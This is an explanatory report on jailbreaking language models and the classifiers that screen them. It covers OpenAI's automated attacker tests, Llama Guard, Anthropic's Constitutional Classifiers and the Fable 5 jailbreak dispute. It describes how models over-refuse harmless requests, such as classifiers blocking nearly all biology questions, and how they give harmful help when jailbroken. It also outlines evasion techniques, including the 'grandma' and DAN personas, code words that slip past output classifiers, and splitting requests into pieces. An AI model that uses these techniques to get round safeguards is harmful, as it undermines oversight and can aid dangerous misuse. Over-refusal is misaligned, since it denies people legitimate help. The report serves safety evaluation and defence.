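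GPT-Red's training was about prompt injection, not role-play. In an indirect injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. In a direct one, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against a different attacker.

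OpenAI addressed that weakness in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by GPT-Red and other attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products, so the scores reflect the model's own refusals.

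Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The gap probably overstates the improvement, because the attackers had instructions to break earlier GPT models. Two equally robust models could each fall for 10% of all possible jailbreaks, with no overlap between the two sets. If testers kept only prompts that beat the first model, it would refuse none of them and the second would refuse them all, making the second look far safer. OpenAI acknowledges it expected the older models to score lower for this reason.

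Half of the prompts came from a separate attacker, which tests whether Astra learned only the habits of the attackers it trained against. But that attacker also targeted older models, so the problem remains. A fairer comparison would let attackers search against Astra for as long as they searched against Sol.

Astra's results on OpenAI's multiturn test are better evidence than the fixed test that its training carried over to new attacks. The attackers in the multiturn test read each answer and change their approach, and Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite unlike those in its training, though its score was still far from perfect.

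For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. Fewer people therefore have legitimate requests refused, but a novelist or security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly flags will have more of them refused.

A later release showed that refusals can disappear between versions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before it came out in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading screening, run with the biology classifiers switched off. An early version rarely refused requests in this test, unlike GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout. The test covered biology, not role-play,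 but a model's resistance to personas could disappear in the same way, so developers need to repeat their jailbreak tests on each new version with the classifiers off.

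## Classifiers that screen requests and replies

When a role-play prompt gets past a model's refusals, a safety classifier may still block the harmful reply. The protection it adds depends largely on which text it screens and what its developers trained it to flag.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built it from the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. A check has four steps:

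1. The operator's software gives Llama Guard a list of harm categories and a description of each. Meta's list covers violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
2. The software adds the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. These are separate tasks. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the request is safe and the reply is not.
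3. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it also lists the categories violated.
4. The probability that it gives to "unsafe" as its first word serves as a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 leads to a block. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let that text through, which means fewer false alarms but more missed harm.

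For training and testing, Inan and colleagues took requests from a collection Anthropic had published, generated replies with one of Meta's models, and had in-house specialists label both. In some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught Llama Guard to apply whatever list it receives, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard also reads its policy at run time.

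Inan and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. The measure combines the two across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On Meta's own test, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for replies, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. About 48% of the requests in Meta's data were unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.48.

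Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's test because it was trained on the same categories. On OpenAI's test data, it scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.856, although adding a few examples to Llama Guard's instructions raised its score to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.588.

These scores don't show how well Llama Guard handles jailbreaks. Inan and colleagues also warn that it may be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it is a language model itself. An attacker could therefore try to manipulate the classifier as well as the chatbot.

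### What a fictional frame hides

The "grandma" prompt asks for a bedtime story, so an input classifier has to predict that the reply will contain instructions for making napalm. An output classifier can check the story itself for those instructions, which are just as usable in a grandmother's voice.

An input classifier can more easily catch a long, distinctive prompt such as DAN, unless someone rewords it. A user may get around an output classifier by asking the chatbot to reply in code words, because a classifier that receives only the reply may not detect what they mean.

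Early filters did little against jailbreak prompts shared online. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Without a filter, the average jailbreak prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the strongest succeeded 99.4% of the time.

| Filter | Text it checked | Reduction for the average prompt | Reduction for the strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Reply | 9.1 points | 43.1 points |
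| OpenChatKit's moderation model | Request and reply | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails | Request | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

The 43.1-point reduction is less impressive when broken down by topic. It was 83.3 points for health advice and 70.7 for legal opinions, but only 19.3 each for malware and fraud. OpenAI's tool had categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for health or legal advice. Some of the most effective personas told the model to swear in every sentence, so the tool may have been flagging abusive language more than harmful help.

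Shen and colleagues suspect that training data limited the filters. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote no explicit hate speech but suggested kinds of racist content that a user could create. A filter trained to recognize slurs could easily miss that reply.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

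Developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies that fit the rules. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks, so the classifiers learn to recognize the same harmful content in many forms. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new data without first collecting real examples.

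The output classifier works while the chatbot is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. For a reply of T tokens, training lowers

λ × next-token loss − Σ [y log p(t) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(t))], summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p(t) is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The next-token loss is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ sets its weight. It helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. Because the system can't undo a decision to stop, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced p(t) during training with the highest estimate so far.

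They then paid people up to $15,000 per report to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Participants tried many techniques, including role-play and DAN-style templates. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best reports mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent, or produced long answers that gained points from the automated grader.

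A sample of the attackers' prompts shows how much the classifiers added to the model's own refusals:

- A model with no safety training gave harmful replies to about 16% of the prompts.
- Safety training reduced this to about 14%.
- Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The starting rate was low probably because the attackers had already changed the questions to get past the classifiers.

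The prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but human attackers had not tested this version.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, people tried to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Role-play scenarios, often placed in the system prompt, were among the most successful strategies.

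The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, it showed that role-play could help beat classifiers trained on requests disguised in many ways.

### False alarms and two-stage screening

The rarer harmful conversations are, the more false alarms a classifier raises for each correct flag. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful conversations and raises about 5,000 false alarms (0.005 × 999,900), so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If its false-alarm rate were ten times lower, it would still raise about 500 false alarms, more than five for every correct flag.

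One solution is to run a second check before refusing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) screen everything with a classifier that needs little compute, then use a more accurate one to check whatever it flags. The first classifier can then raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

Testers had beaten the older system by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having Claude use harmless words for dangerous substances. The new "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with the request, so it can recognize a code that the user set up earlier. This should also help with role-play when the user defines the character or the fictional terms in the request.

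Heavy disguises also hurt attackers by making the model's answers less accurate. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

In the final system, the low-compute classifier is a probe, a simple formula that turns the main model's activations into a harm score. The model already computes these activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

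Training a probe to score unfinished replies is tricky, because a harmful story and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences. If half of the stories with a given opening turn out to be harmful, an ordinary loss teaches the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the loss at position t the weight

w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), summed over all positions s

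where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and a positive score indicates harm. Suppose that the opening scores −3 and a later recipe scores 3. The recipe then has about 400 times the weight of the opening, so training hardly penalizes the probe for treating the opening as safe. A harmless story that gets a high score at any point still produces a large loss.

If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The table compares four systems. A "serious break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

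| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage screening without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

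The reduction in compute is clearer than the gain in safety. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaks. If the attempts were independent and the final system were no better, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through, which makes the systems harder to compare.

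Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also failed to find one for the two-stage system that lacked a probe, but experts outside the bounty program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows that a system is hard for its participants to break, but more skilled attackers may still succeed.

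Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation. The system's refusal rate is low partly because its constitution covers only a few kinds of weapons. Most fiction should therefore pass, including stories about murder. But a persona that gets Claude to write a blackmail letter would not trigger the classifiers, so only the model's own refusals and any other safeguards could prevent it.

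### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. SecurityWeek reported that a bounty program of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak before the release. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

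Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots and said that the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic said that its strongest protections were classifiers that run separately from the model, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them to get dangerous content. It also said that some of the examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

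The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". If Fable 5 gave help it had been trained to refuse, that was a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the help was of little use. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that defeat its core safeguards and yield meaningful help with something very dangerous. Its distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound, but is reassuring only for topics the classifiers cover. Anthropic did not list psychological manipulation among those topics at launch.

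On June 12, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that had fewer safeguards and was available to selected users. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the suspension after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, not because of Pliny's claim. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained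 that the order gave no details of the government's concern. It argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty program for AI models, was less favorable, saying it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 and expected more once the model returned. The company has a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks, and a count doesn't show how much harm each one would enable. But 0DIN's claim is consistent with Anthropic's admission that its safeguards can't stop every narrow jailbreak.

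The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic then published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

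- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. The Amazon finding would get CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is right.

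A shared scale would make it easier to tell an embarrassing jailbreak from a dangerous one. But a score depends on what other models can already do, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe as rival models gain the same abilities, even if it enables the same harm. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help rate a persona that draws out harassment or advice on self-harm.

Some people complained that Fable 5's classifiers blocked too much. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and at launch they blocked almost all questions about biology.

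In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent there, so a crime writer who asks Fable 5 for technical details about a poison may get an answer from Opus 5.
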